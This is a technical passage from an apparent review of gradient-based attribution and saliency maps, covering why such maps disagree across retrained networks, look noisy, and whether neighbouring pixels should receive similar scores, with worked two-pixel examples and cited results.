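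A map can be wrong about the true function because the network learned something else, or because the attribution method describes the network badly. To separate the two, Krell and colleagues calculated faithfulness scores, which compare a map with the network rather than the true function. One test sets 50 random cells to zero, repeats this 30 times, and checks whether the output changes most when the zeroed cells have the highest total attribution. Another changes one cell at a time. Neither score fell much as the correlation rose, so they attribute the spread mainly to differences between the networks.

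For four of the ten networks, they also grouped the cells into superpixels, which were square blocks of up to 8 by 8 cells. Agreement with the truth was substantially higher for 2 by 2 blocks than for single cells. The networks had apparently learned to use the same small neighbourhoods but different cells within them. Scoring each block as a unit with SHAP gave almost the same result as adding up the SHAP scores of its cells. The researchers take this as further evidence that correlation had not distorted the SHAP scores, since grouping the correlated cells should otherwise have changed the result.

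That last argument is weak. Because the function has no interactions between cells, a block's Shapley value equals the sum of its cells' values regardless of correlations, provided that removed cells are replaced without regard to the others. Any network that learned the function well would pass the check. For FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and others had earlier found that scoring features at different scales could produce opposite explanations of the model.

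The results for a million examples are better evidence, because the correlations in those datasets were just as strong. If the correlations had caused the attribution methods to fail, more training data would not have helped. The targets contained no noise, so even tiny differences between neighbouring cells were informative. Real labels are noisier, so real networks would presumably need more data to agree.

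Outside such experiments the true contributions are unknown, but anyone with enough compute can train a network several times and compare the maps. In this study, maps that agreed more with each other also agreed more with the true contributions, and the relationship was roughly linear. Disagreement between retrained networks is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because the networks may share a preference that comes from the training procedure, as in the two-pixel example with weight decay.

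### Equally accurate networks

Statisticians call a set of models with nearly the same accuracy a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied such sets on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. For each setting they trained 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the units that dropout randomly switches off during training, or all three at once. On CIFAR-10 the networks were about 86% accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

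They then took pairs of networks that assigned an input to the same class and counted how many of the highest-scoring features the two maps shared. Networks of similar accuracy could differ in the features they seemed to use. Of the sources of randomness, the starting weights generally had the largest effect for the tables, while for images the sources had more similar effects. The number of near-best networks poorly predicted how much their maps disagreed.

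These datasets contain correlated inputs, but Apicella and colleagues did not vary the correlation, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement it caused. They also caution that different maps are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Poiret and colleagues, whom they cite, found that explanations within a Rashomon set become more consistent with more training data, as also happened with the ocean grids.

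How to handle the disagreement depends on the purpose of the map. Krell and colleagues discuss work on weather models by Flora and colleagues, who conclude that an explanation that holds for only one model in a Rashomon set can help to debug that model but may be misleading about the weather.

### How much of a map lies along the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, had earlier proposed that maps are more structured and explanatory the closer they are to the tangent directions. They measured this as

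‖Pφ‖ / ‖φ‖

where φ is the map, P keeps only its tangent part, and the bars denote length. If the tangent direction is the diagonal, the gradients of A, B and C score about 0.71, 1 and 0. A random map scores about √(k/d), because its squared length is spread evenly over all d directions and only k of them are tangent.

They used six datasets: three of handwritten characters, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. They knew the manifold exactly for one of them, MNIST32, because they had generated its 32 by 32 pixel digits from lists of 10 numbers. A random map of such a digit scores about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1, while the gradient averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. The score is a ratio of lengths, so 0.31 means that only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length was tangent to the manifold. On every dataset, the gradient scored above random but below gradient times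 input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

More accurate networks don't necessarily have gradients that are better aligned with the data manifold. On MNIST32, alignment rose quickly early in training, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem in which a classifier with no errors has a gradient orthogonal to the manifold for about half the data.

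In their user study, 30 students compared pairs of images. When asked which map better highlighted the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph, they chose gradient times input in 217 of 300 cases, chose the gradient in 36, and saw no difference in the other 47. They were also asked which of two images was more structured. They chose the tangent part of a digit's map over the orthogonal part in 580 of 600 cases and never chose the orthogonal part. When both images were complete maps of the same digit, they chose the one with the larger tangent fraction 315 times and the other 143 times.

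The two digit tasks test whether tangent maps look orderly, but tangent maps of digits are nearly guaranteed to look orderly. The tangent directions of a digit are small changes to its strokes, so any combination of them looks like strokes, whatever the network does. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that even a random map has structure if it is tangent, so they regard alignment with the tangent space as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

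### Robust training

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered slightly to mislead it, so that it learns to resist such changes. On MNIST32, it raised the average tangent fraction of the gradient from 0.31 to 0.68. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed in 2019 that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, and Kaur and colleagues named these perceptually aligned gradients.

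Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. If u is a small random disturbance,

f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · u

so the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, ∇f(x). For disturbances in orthogonal directions only, it is proportional to the squared length of the orthogonal part. A gradient is therefore mostly tangent exactly when the model responds little to orthogonal noise compared with noise in general.

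Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but the network needs some sensitivity in tangent directions to distinguish the classes. Orthogonal sensitivity is easier to remove because the network can fit the data without it. Weight decay likewise reduces orthogonal sensitivity in the two-pixel model when it moves the weights from (1, 0) towards (0.5, 0.5).

The CIFAR-10 experiments fit this account. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to orthogonal noise than to tangent noise. Stronger robust training at first reduced mainly the orthogonal sensitivity. Beyond a certain point, tangent sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues also found that the networks' gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to produce natural-looking pictures, at intermediate levels of robustness.

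They also divide a picture into a signal, such as the animal, and a distractor, such as a background unrelated to the class. They argue, less convincingly, that the best possible classifier has a gradient of zero on the distractor. Suppressor variables are a counterexample, because the best classifier uses them even though they are unrelated to the class. The claim needs the additional assumption that the distractor is independent of the signal within each class. A background that reveals the lighting on an object violates this assumption.

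Robust training also produces a different network. The cleaner map describes that network, so it isn't a better map of the original one.

### Is the orthogonal part meaningless?

Bordt and colleagues conclude that the orthogonal part of a map is not an explanation, even if it is highly relevant to the model. That is reasonable for a scientist using the model to learn about the data, since the data barely determine this part and retraining the network may change it. But the orthogonal part may still contain information about the model.

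Suppose the second pixel of a camera fails and always reads zero. Model A still returns x₁, while model B returns x₁/2. The original gradients, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), predict this difference. After projection onto the diagonal, both maps are (0.5, 0.5), so an engineer could no longer tell from the maps which model depends less on the broken pixel.

The bank's manipulated model is similar. Its map is misleading about how the bank treats current applicants, but the large weights are real. If the tax rate rose from 0.4 to 0.41, the added term would change from zero to −10 times income, enough to outweigh the original weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The projected map is better evidence of discrimination today, but the unprojected map better shows what could go wrong if the tax law changed.

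Attackers deliberately exploit orthogonal directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 95%, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. A small change was therefore enough to make the network assign almost any noise to almost any class. When an attacker altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

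Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had confident regions of lower dimension. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, and the main directions of variation were hardly closer to those of natural images than chance would produce. In a few classes with especially low-dimensional regions, the adjusted noise began to look like a recognisable horse or dog. Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks will remain vulnerable until their confident regions are about as small as the sets of images that people recognise. Even if they are wrong, a map without its orthogonal part would omit much of the sensitivity that makes the attacks possible.

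The boundary between tangent and orthogonal is also partly a matter of choice. At a correlation of 0.95, the two pixels' values lie near the diagonal but not on it. Treating the diagonal as the manifold would give the edge detector a map of zeros, although its output has a standard deviation of 0.32 on real pictures. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in real image datasets. For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder with 144 dimensions, many more than the 10 or so that Salvatore and colleagues measured for a single class. With too few dimensions, the projection removes faint but real variation, such as edges and fine texture, that a classifier may depend on.

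## Why gradient maps look noisy

Gradient maps look speckled, with high scores on seemingly random pixels. Correlated data leave much of a network's gradient undetermined, but that alone doesn't explain the speckle. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists three explanations that researchers had proposed. The scattered pixels might really matter to the network, the gradient might change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, or the output might have levelled off, leaving important pixels with small gradients. Later work also pointed to pooling layers, random starting weights and the patches into which vision transformers divide an image.

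### Gradients that jump between nearby inputs

Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible images into a vast number of small regions, and its gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the borders. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a short line of images that a person could not tell apart and the network always classified correctly. The derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

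A variant of model B shows how this can happen while the output barely changes:

f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.01 sin(100x₁)

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the derivative for x₁ is 0.5 + cos(100x₁), which varies between −0.5 and 1.5, and changing x₁ by about 0.03 can take it from one extreme to the other.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

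SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

In the example, averaging over many samples multiplies the ripple's part of the derivative by e^(−(100σ)²/2). With σ = 0.03, that factor is about 0.01, so the score for x₁ is very close to 0.5. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, which they chose by looking at the maps. They found the largest improvement for objects on uniform backgrounds. They caution that sharply fluctuating gradients may not fully explain why the method works, because noise may affect some textures more than others.

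Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the same trade-off in terms of frequencies. These frequencies run along the brightness values of a pixel, like the ripple above, not across the picture. Differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency, which exaggerates fast ripples, while added noise suppresses them. In SmoothGrad, a wave sin(kx) has a weight proportional to k · e^(−k²σ²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ, so the noise level σ selects a band of frequencies. Mehrpanah et al. also prove that, for a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, two noise levels can give contradictory attributions for the same prediction.

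SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, not over neighbouring pixels. The edge detector C has the gradient (1, −1) at every input, so SmoothGrad returns (1, −1) however much noise it adds. SmoothGrad can remove speckle only if the speckle changes from one noisy copy to the next.

### Integrated Gradients and the path through blurred images

Integrated Gradients deals with outputs that have levelled off. It adds up the gradients on a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

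IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over perhaps 50 steps. For the unit max(0, 1 − a − b), the derivative for each input is −1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second, so each input scores −½. These scores are also the Shapley values, and they add up to the full change in output, unlike the gradient-times-input scores.

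Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a line, which does not necessarily give a smoother map. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured an average spatial frequency of 0.396 for Integrated Gradients maps and 0.390 for plain gradient maps from a convolutional ReLU network, where lower means smoother. Multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ also copies edges from the picture into the map. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, the map could never highlight a black ball on a white background.

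Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replace the straight line with a path through blurred copies of the picture. If L_α is the picture after a Gaussian blur of scale α, then

BlurIGᵢ(x) = ∫ ∂f(L_α)/∂L_α,ᵢ · ∂L_α,ᵢ/∂α dα, from α = ∞ to α = 0

The calculation starts with a picture so blurred that it contains no usable information, and sharpens it in small steps. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel and adds the product to the pixel's score. The scores add up to the model's output for the original picture minus its output for the fully blurred one. Gaussian blurring never strengthens a local maximum or minimum, so the path introduces no shapes that the original picture lacks. A straight path from a random-noise baseline can introduce such shapes, which Xu and colleagues blame for spurious scores outside the starfish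 in one picture.

The choice of baseline alone can decide whether two neighbouring pixels get equal scores or scores of opposite sign. Fully blurring the pair (1, 0.8) gives (0.9, 0.9). As the picture sharpens again, x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1. Model C's gradient is (1, −1), so both pixels score 0.1, whereas with a baseline of zeros they scored 1 and −0.8. Model B, which averages the pixels, now gives them scores of 0.05 and −0.05.

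Blur IG also shows the level of detail at which a prediction arises. Most of the score for a Maltese dog accumulated at blur widths below 3 pixels, and most of the score for a steel arch bridge at widths between 3 and 6. For a carton of eggnog that a network recognised correctly, Blur IG highlighted the label, while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar containers without the label as water jugs, which suggests that it relied on the label to recognise the eggnog.

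### Max-pooling and strided convolution

Networks shrink a picture as they process it. One way is max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. For example, a simple network could split a 4 by 4 patch of similarly bright pixels into four 2 by 2 blocks and output the sum of the four maxima.

| Row | Brightness | Gradient with max-pooling | Gradient with average-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
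| 1 | 50, 52, 61, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 2 | 51, 53, 62, 63 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 48, 47, 58, 59 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4 | 46, 45, 57, 56 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

The block maxima are 53, 63, 48 and 59, which sum to an output of 223. Only those four pixels receive any gradient, although their neighbours are almost as bright. With average-pooling, the output is 217 and every pixel receives the same gradient. If the whole patch becomes one unit brighter, both outputs rise by 4, which matches their gradients. But if only the top left pixel rises from 50 to 54, it becomes the new maximum of its block. The max-pooling output then rises by 1, although that pixel's gradient was 0, and the block's gradient of 1 moves to that pixel. Noise of a few units would also change which pixel is the maximum, so SmoothGrad would spread the gradient over each block.

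A strided convolution shrinks the picture by applying its filter only at every second position, or less often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a stride of 2 and a 2 by 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter multiplies each pixel by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 for one pixel in every block and 1 for the other three. This pattern repeats across the whole picture. Unlike the max-pooling pattern, it is the same for every input, so SmoothGrad can't remove it.

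In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and found that the gradient gained high-frequency power at the downsampling steps. An untrained network had a similar profile, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling, much of the high-frequency power disappeared. They acknowledge that measurements from different stages are hard to compare because the gradient also changes size between stages, so this replacement is better evidence than the increases from stage to stage. In VGG-16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 also produced less high-frequency power than a stride of 2 or 4.

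### Filtering the map

Grad-CAM avoids the fine detail by never computing it. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose output consists of many small grids A₁, A₂, …, called channels. The weight α_k of a channel is the average gradient of the class score over that channel's positions, and the map is

max(0, Σ α_k A_k)

enlarged to the size of the picture. In a ResNet-50 with an input of 224 by 224 pixels, this layer has only 7 by 7 positions, so the map has 49 independent scores. Enlargement by linear interpolation spreads the difference between two neighbouring scores over 32 pixels. The map would look smooth even if the 49 scores were random numbers, so its smoothness is no evidence about the network.

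Muzellec and colleagues instead filter the full gradient. They had averaged the Fourier spectra of attribution maps over 1,000 images and found more high-frequency power in maps from gradient methods than in maps from methods that only alter the input and observe the output. Their remedy, FORGrad, replaces the gradient in any gradient method with

∇_σ f(x) = F⁻¹(M_σ · F(∇f(x)))

where F is the Fourier transform across the picture and M_σ sets every frequency above the cut-off σ to zero. They choose the cut-off separately for each network and method by testing a range of values on 1,280 images. They keep the one with the highest insertion score minus deletion score. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty picture first and should raise the class probability quickly, while deletion removes them first and should lower it quickly.

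On 1,280 other images, FORGrad raised the combined score from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient on a ResNet-50 and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. Two methods that were already among the best, VarGrad and SquareGrad, hardly changed. A second run, with random noise in place of the missing pixels, gives the two parts separately:

| Method | Deletion, before → after (lower is better) | Insertion, before → after (higher is better) |
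|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

Nearly all the improvement is in insertion. This is probably not mainly because networks recognise connected patches more easily than scattered dots. In a control experiment, random smooth blobs had an insertion score of 0.187 and randomly scattered pixels 0.179, a much smaller difference than FORGrad made for the plain gradient. In deletion, the scattered pixels did much better than the blobs (0.138 against 0.205) and nearly as well as the real gradient (0.127). Deletion scores therefore depend heavily on how scattered a map is, so they can't be used to tell whether the filter removed useful information.

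For the two-pixel models, a filter that removes the difference between neighbouring pixels has the same effect as projecting the gradients onto the diagonal. Both produce a blank map for the edge detector.

### Random initialisation

In Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, the noise is the part of a map that changes when someone trains the same network again. They trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, to accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1%. For every picture they calculated the mean of the 30 gradient maps, μ, and the standard deviation at each pixel, s. The signal-to-noise ratio

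‖μ‖ / ‖s‖

averaged 0.59. This implies that only about a quarter of a typical map's squared length is common to all the networks. The ratio was lower for deeper networks and tended to be higher for wider ones. Networks with identical starting weights also had different maps, because the order of the training examples still varied.

SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all had the same problem, and Grad-CAM had it to a lesser degree. The maps differed in which areas they highlighted as well as in speckle. For one picture of a golf ball, the highlighted areas of two networks barely overlapped, and blurring would not make such maps agree. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of n networks, which reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√n. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio should rise from 0.59 to about 3.2.

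Averaging the gradients of several networks gives the exact gradient of their average output, so the cleaner map is accurate for the ensemble, though not for any single network in it.

### Patches in vision transformers

Gradient maps of vision transformers often show a grid, even though these models have no max-pooling. A typical vision transformer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same linear layer to each patch, which is in effect a convolution with a stride of 16. Within each patch, the gradient is a weighted sum of fixed patterns given by that layer's weights. The proportions differ from patch to patch, so scores can change abruptly at a border even where the image doesn't.

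Remedies for convolutional networks have had less effect on transformers. On one transformer, FORGrad improved the plain gradient's combined score only from 0.09 to 0.10. In the 2025 measurements by Mehrpanah and colleagues, SmoothGrad lowered the average spatial frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 for a ResNet-50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 for a transformer.

*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces a second problem in transformers to layers that multiply or divide one function of the input by another. For f(x) = x · x, gradient times input is 2x², twice the output. Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It divides by the standard deviation of its input, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, and gradient times input therefore sums to about zero. LibraGrad treats the standard deviation, the attention weights and similar factors as constants when it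 computes the gradient. On a deletion test averaged over four datasets, this raised the score of FullGrad+, which adds up gradient times input over all layers, from 48.1 to 62.8. Plain gradient times input improved only from 37.0 to 38.1.

DAVE, the method that Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, developed for transformers, makes a similar simplification and then attacks the grid directly. They write each layer as L(x)x plus a constant, where L(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. Its derivative has two parts:

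L(x) + (the change in L as x changes) · x

DAVE keeps only L(x) and multiplies these matrices across the layers to get one weight per pixel, W(x). It then shifts, rotates and sometimes flips the picture at random, adds noise, computes the weights and reverses the transformation. The map is the average over about 50 such copies, multiplied by the picture:

DAVE(x) = x · (1/T) Σ τ_t⁻¹(W(τ_t(x + ε_t)))

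where τ_t is the random transformation. The patch grid stays in place while the object moves. When DAVE moves the object back, the grid lands somewhere different each time and averages out.

Wróbel and colleagues tested this on mosaics of four photographs from different classes, where a map with evenly spread scores would put 25% of its positive score in the correct photograph. On the transformer DeiT-III, DAVE put 65.8% there, compared with 53.8% for the best competitor and 30.0% for gradient times input. On the older ViT-B, DAVE led by less than two percentage points, and another method put more of its score inside objects' bounding boxes. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the class probability fell most slowly with DAVE.

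These are good results for finding objects. But DAVE discards part of the network's real response to small changes, and averages away any dependence on where an object lies relative to the patch grid. If a transformer misclassified an object only when a patch border cut through it, DAVE's map would be unlikely to show why.

### Are the high frequencies artefacts?

Speckle in a plain gradient map belongs to the exact derivative of the network, so calling it an artefact can't mean that the computer made a mistake. The more defensible claim is that it predicts little about how the network responds to realistic changes. For a small change δ, the predicted response is

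Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · δᵢ

Fine detail in the gradient affects this sum only if δ also contains fine detail, and realistic changes contain little of it. In the two-pixel example, the average has 39 times the variance of the half-difference, so a model's coefficient for the half-difference must be about six times its coefficient for the average for the two to affect the output equally.

Muzellec and colleagues tested the claim by adding a change ε to pictures and comparing the network's output with the gradient's prediction. Keeping only the gradient's lowest frequencies gave nearly the same error as using the full gradient, while shuffled, random and all-zero gradients did worse. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative, but the test's result depends on the pattern of ε. If ε brightens every pixel equally, the filter can't change the prediction for any network, including the edge detector.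 If ε is a checkerboard, the filtered gradient predicts no change in the output.

Herdt and colleagues' results also support the claim. They replaced the strided convolutions after the first with smoother layers and trained the new layers to imitate the originals. A ResNet-50's accuracy barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%. Across five networks, the total variation of gradient maps at hidden layers, a measure of their roughness, fell by 31.5% on average, even though they had already applied SmoothGrad to both sets of maps. Much of the roughness was evidently unnecessary for the predictions. But when they instead averaged the original layers over one-pixel shifts, without retraining, the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 73% to 53%, because the trained network depended on the exact alignment that produces the checkerboard.

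Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that speckle reflects real, abrupt transitions in the network's function. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend, using the smooth replacement

(1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

which approaches a ReLU as β grows. On four datasets, sharper bends led to rougher gradients. With β = 0.9 the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient was 0.202, about half that of the ReLU network, with no filtering of the map. The experiment shows that pooling and strides aren't the only cause. They also propose treating any change in a map's average frequency as a loss of faithfulness, which is less convincing. By that measure, moving the whole map to the wrong side of the picture would cost nothing.

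Kim and colleagues took the opposite view. They covered one corner of every CIFAR-10 training picture with random pixels, found that the trained network's gradient was not zero there, and concluded that gradient maps can be misleading. But the network may be sensitive to the corner even though the pixels there are unrelated to the class, in which case the gradient correctly reveals a flaw in the network.

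Whether the speckle matters therefore depends on which changes a user cares about. A change in lighting alters large areas together, so the speckle is mostly irrelevant and filtering makes the map easier to read. Filtering is riskier for fine details such as fur, lettering or small lesions. One of FORGrad's best cut-offs was 10 cycles per image, which removes bright-dark-bright patterns in the map that are less than 22 pixels wide. Like projection onto the data manifold, filtering also hides sensitivity that attackers can exploit.

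## Should neighbouring pixels receive similar scores?

Blurring a speckled map makes it easier to read. Many people also expect it to make the map more accurate, because they assume neighbouring pixels matter about equally. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) even train networks to give neighbouring pixels similar scores.

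There are three main arguments for giving neighbouring pixels similar scores. If two inputs are highly correlated, they must have similar correlations with the output. If the data can't distinguish between several models, one that spreads its weight over neighbouring pixels may be the best guess. And if every score contains some error, averaging neighbouring scores should reduce it.

### Smooth maps, stable maps and smooth models

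"Smooth" can describe a map or a model, and people often confuse both kinds of smoothness with stability. A map is spatially smooth when neighbouring positions have similar scores. A model is smooth when its gradient changes gradually as the input changes. Stability means that slightly different inputs receive similar maps. A smooth model therefore has stable gradient maps, but those maps needn't be spatially smooth.

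The edge detector C returns x₁ − x₂, a smooth function whose gradient is (1, −1) for every input. Its map is therefore perfectly stable, but the two neighbouring pixels receive opposite scores. The map of sin(100(x₁ + x₂)) is spatially smooth, because both pixels always have the same gradient, but it is unstable. Raising x₁ by 0.03 can change both scores from about 100 to about −100.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the link between smooth models and stable maps for a network with one layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the list of weights and H is a smooth function. The gradient is H′(w · x) times w. For two inputs x and x′, the gradient maps differ by at most

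max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″, the second derivative, measures how sharply H bends. The weights affect this bound only through their overall length, ‖w‖. If someone shuffled the weights among the pixels at random, the bound would stay the same, but a map with a recognisable shape would turn into static.

### Measuring roughness

The usual measure of a map's roughness is its total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring scores:

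TV(φ) = Σ |φ_{i+1,j} − φ_{i,j}| + |φ_{i,j+1} − φ_{i,j}|

Here φ_{i,j} is the score in row i and column j. The gradients of models A, B and C have total variations of 1, 0 and 2. Halving every score also halves the total variation, so a fair comparison requires maps on the same scale.

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) takes the absolute value of every score, scales the results to run from 0 to 1, and divides the total variation by the number of pixels. It also repeats the measurement on smaller and smaller blurred copies of the map, so that coarse roughness counts as well as fine speckle. One drawback is that taking absolute values turns C's gradient into (1, 1), which has no variation.

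Goh and colleagues' results suggest that a smoother map isn't always better. They made Integrated Gradients maps of 1,000 photographs for the network DenseNet-121. The maps were rougher with a random-noise baseline than with a black one (1.62 against 1.52 on the multi-scale measure). But when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring regions with noise, the class score fell further for the rougher maps, so these maps had identified more influential regions. This test may favour the noise baseline somewhat, because it too replaces pixels with noise.

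### A bound on correlations

For association maps, some similarity between neighbours is a mathematical necessity. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let y be any output, scaled to have variance 1. Then

corr(x₁, y) − corr(x₂, y) = cov(x₁ − x₂, y)

|cov(x₁ − x₂, y)| ≤ sd(x₁ − x₂) · sd(y) = √(2(1 − ρ))

The first line holds because a correlation equals a covariance when both variances are 1. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so the bound holds for deep networks as well as linear models.

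For adjacent pixels in photographs, with ρ = 0.95, their correlations with the output can differ by at most 0.316. For successive ECG samples, with ρ = 0.99, the limit is 0.141. The limit rises quickly with distance between pixels, reaching 0.63 at 4 pixels, where ρ is about 0.8, and 0.84 at 32 pixels.

Model C reaches the bound: its correlations with the two pixels are 0.158 and −0.158, which differ by 0.316. It does so because the output's covariance with x₁ − x₂ is greatest when the output is a multiple of x₁ − x₂, as C's is. Model A's correlations are 1 and 0.95, which differ by only 0.05.

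C also shows that the theorem guarantees little when all the correlations are weak. Its two scores are close together on a scale from −1 to 1, but they have opposite signs. Many programs scale the colours so that the largest score in a map gets the strongest colour. In these programs, C's association map would have one bright red and one bright blue pixel, just like its gradient map.

The theorem applies to correlations across many pictures, but most people who look at an attribution map want to understand one picture. PatternLocal comes closer to this by estimating covariances from training examples similar to that picture. These covariances obey the same kind of bound, but ρ is then the correlation among the similar examples, which may be much lower than in the whole dataset. Gradients have no such bound. If the pixels are perfectly correlated, a model with the gradient (100, −99) has the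 same outputs on the data as model A.

### Choosing between models that fit equally well

The second argument starts from that freedom. If many lists of weights fit the data about equally well, choosing between them requires another criterion, which could be a preference for similar weights on neighbouring inputs.

Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, built this preference into linear regression. Their fused lasso adds two penalties to the squared error:

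λ₁ Σ |wᵢ| + λ₂ Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁|

The fused lasso uses two penalties. The first pushes the weights towards zero, as in the ordinary lasso, and the second pushes each weight towards the next one. *A path algorithm for the Fused Lasso Signal Approximator* (2009) describes a version for images, which penalises differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours. It also states that the method helps when the coefficients of the true model are closely related to their neighbours.

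The two-pixel image is an example in which this condition can fail. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁, as in model A, and the penalty is 0.05 · |w₁ − w₂|. The weights that minimise the mean squared error plus the penalty are then exactly (0.5, 0.5), which is model B. The squared error is 2.5% of the target's variance, so the penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. If the correct answer is x₁ − x₂, the same penalty shrinks the weights from (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5). A penalty twice as strong reduces both weights to zero, so the model returns 0 for every picture, even though the weights (1, −1) would give the correct answer every time.

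### Smooth maps of the brain

Researchers who predict what people see or do from brain scans have relied on such penalties for years. A functional MRI scan measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, but a study may have only a hundred scans, so the data leave the weights of even a linear model largely undetermined. Michel, Gramfort and colleagues (2011), in *Total variation regularization for fMRI-based prediction of behaviour*, penalised the total variation of the weights:

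TV(w) = Σ √((Δ_x w)² + (Δ_y w)² + (Δ_z w)²)

where Δ_x w, Δ_y w and Δ_z w are the differences between a voxel's weight and those of its neighbours in the three directions. The justification was anatomical. They expected the predictive information to lie in connected regions of the brain and not in voxels scattered at random.

They first tested the method on 100 artificial scans of 12 by 12 by 12 voxels, in which the quantity to predict depended on four small cubes. They blurred the scans to imitate the correlations in real ones. Only the model with the total-variation penalty recovered the four cubes. The elastic net, which combines the lasso with weight decay, found only some of their voxels. Support vector regression, then the standard method in the field, produced a smooth map that looked nothing like the correct one, presumably because it spread weight over every voxel correlated with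 the cubes. A smooth map can therefore be wrong. However, the test favoured the total-variation penalty, because the correct weights were constant within compact blocks, as the penalty assumes.

In the real data, ten people looked at objects of three sizes, and the models had to predict the size from the scan. The table shows the share of variance each model explained.

| Method | New scans of the same person | Scans of a new person |
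|---|---|---|
| Total-variation penalty | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Elastic net | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Support vector regression | 0.82 | 0.77 |

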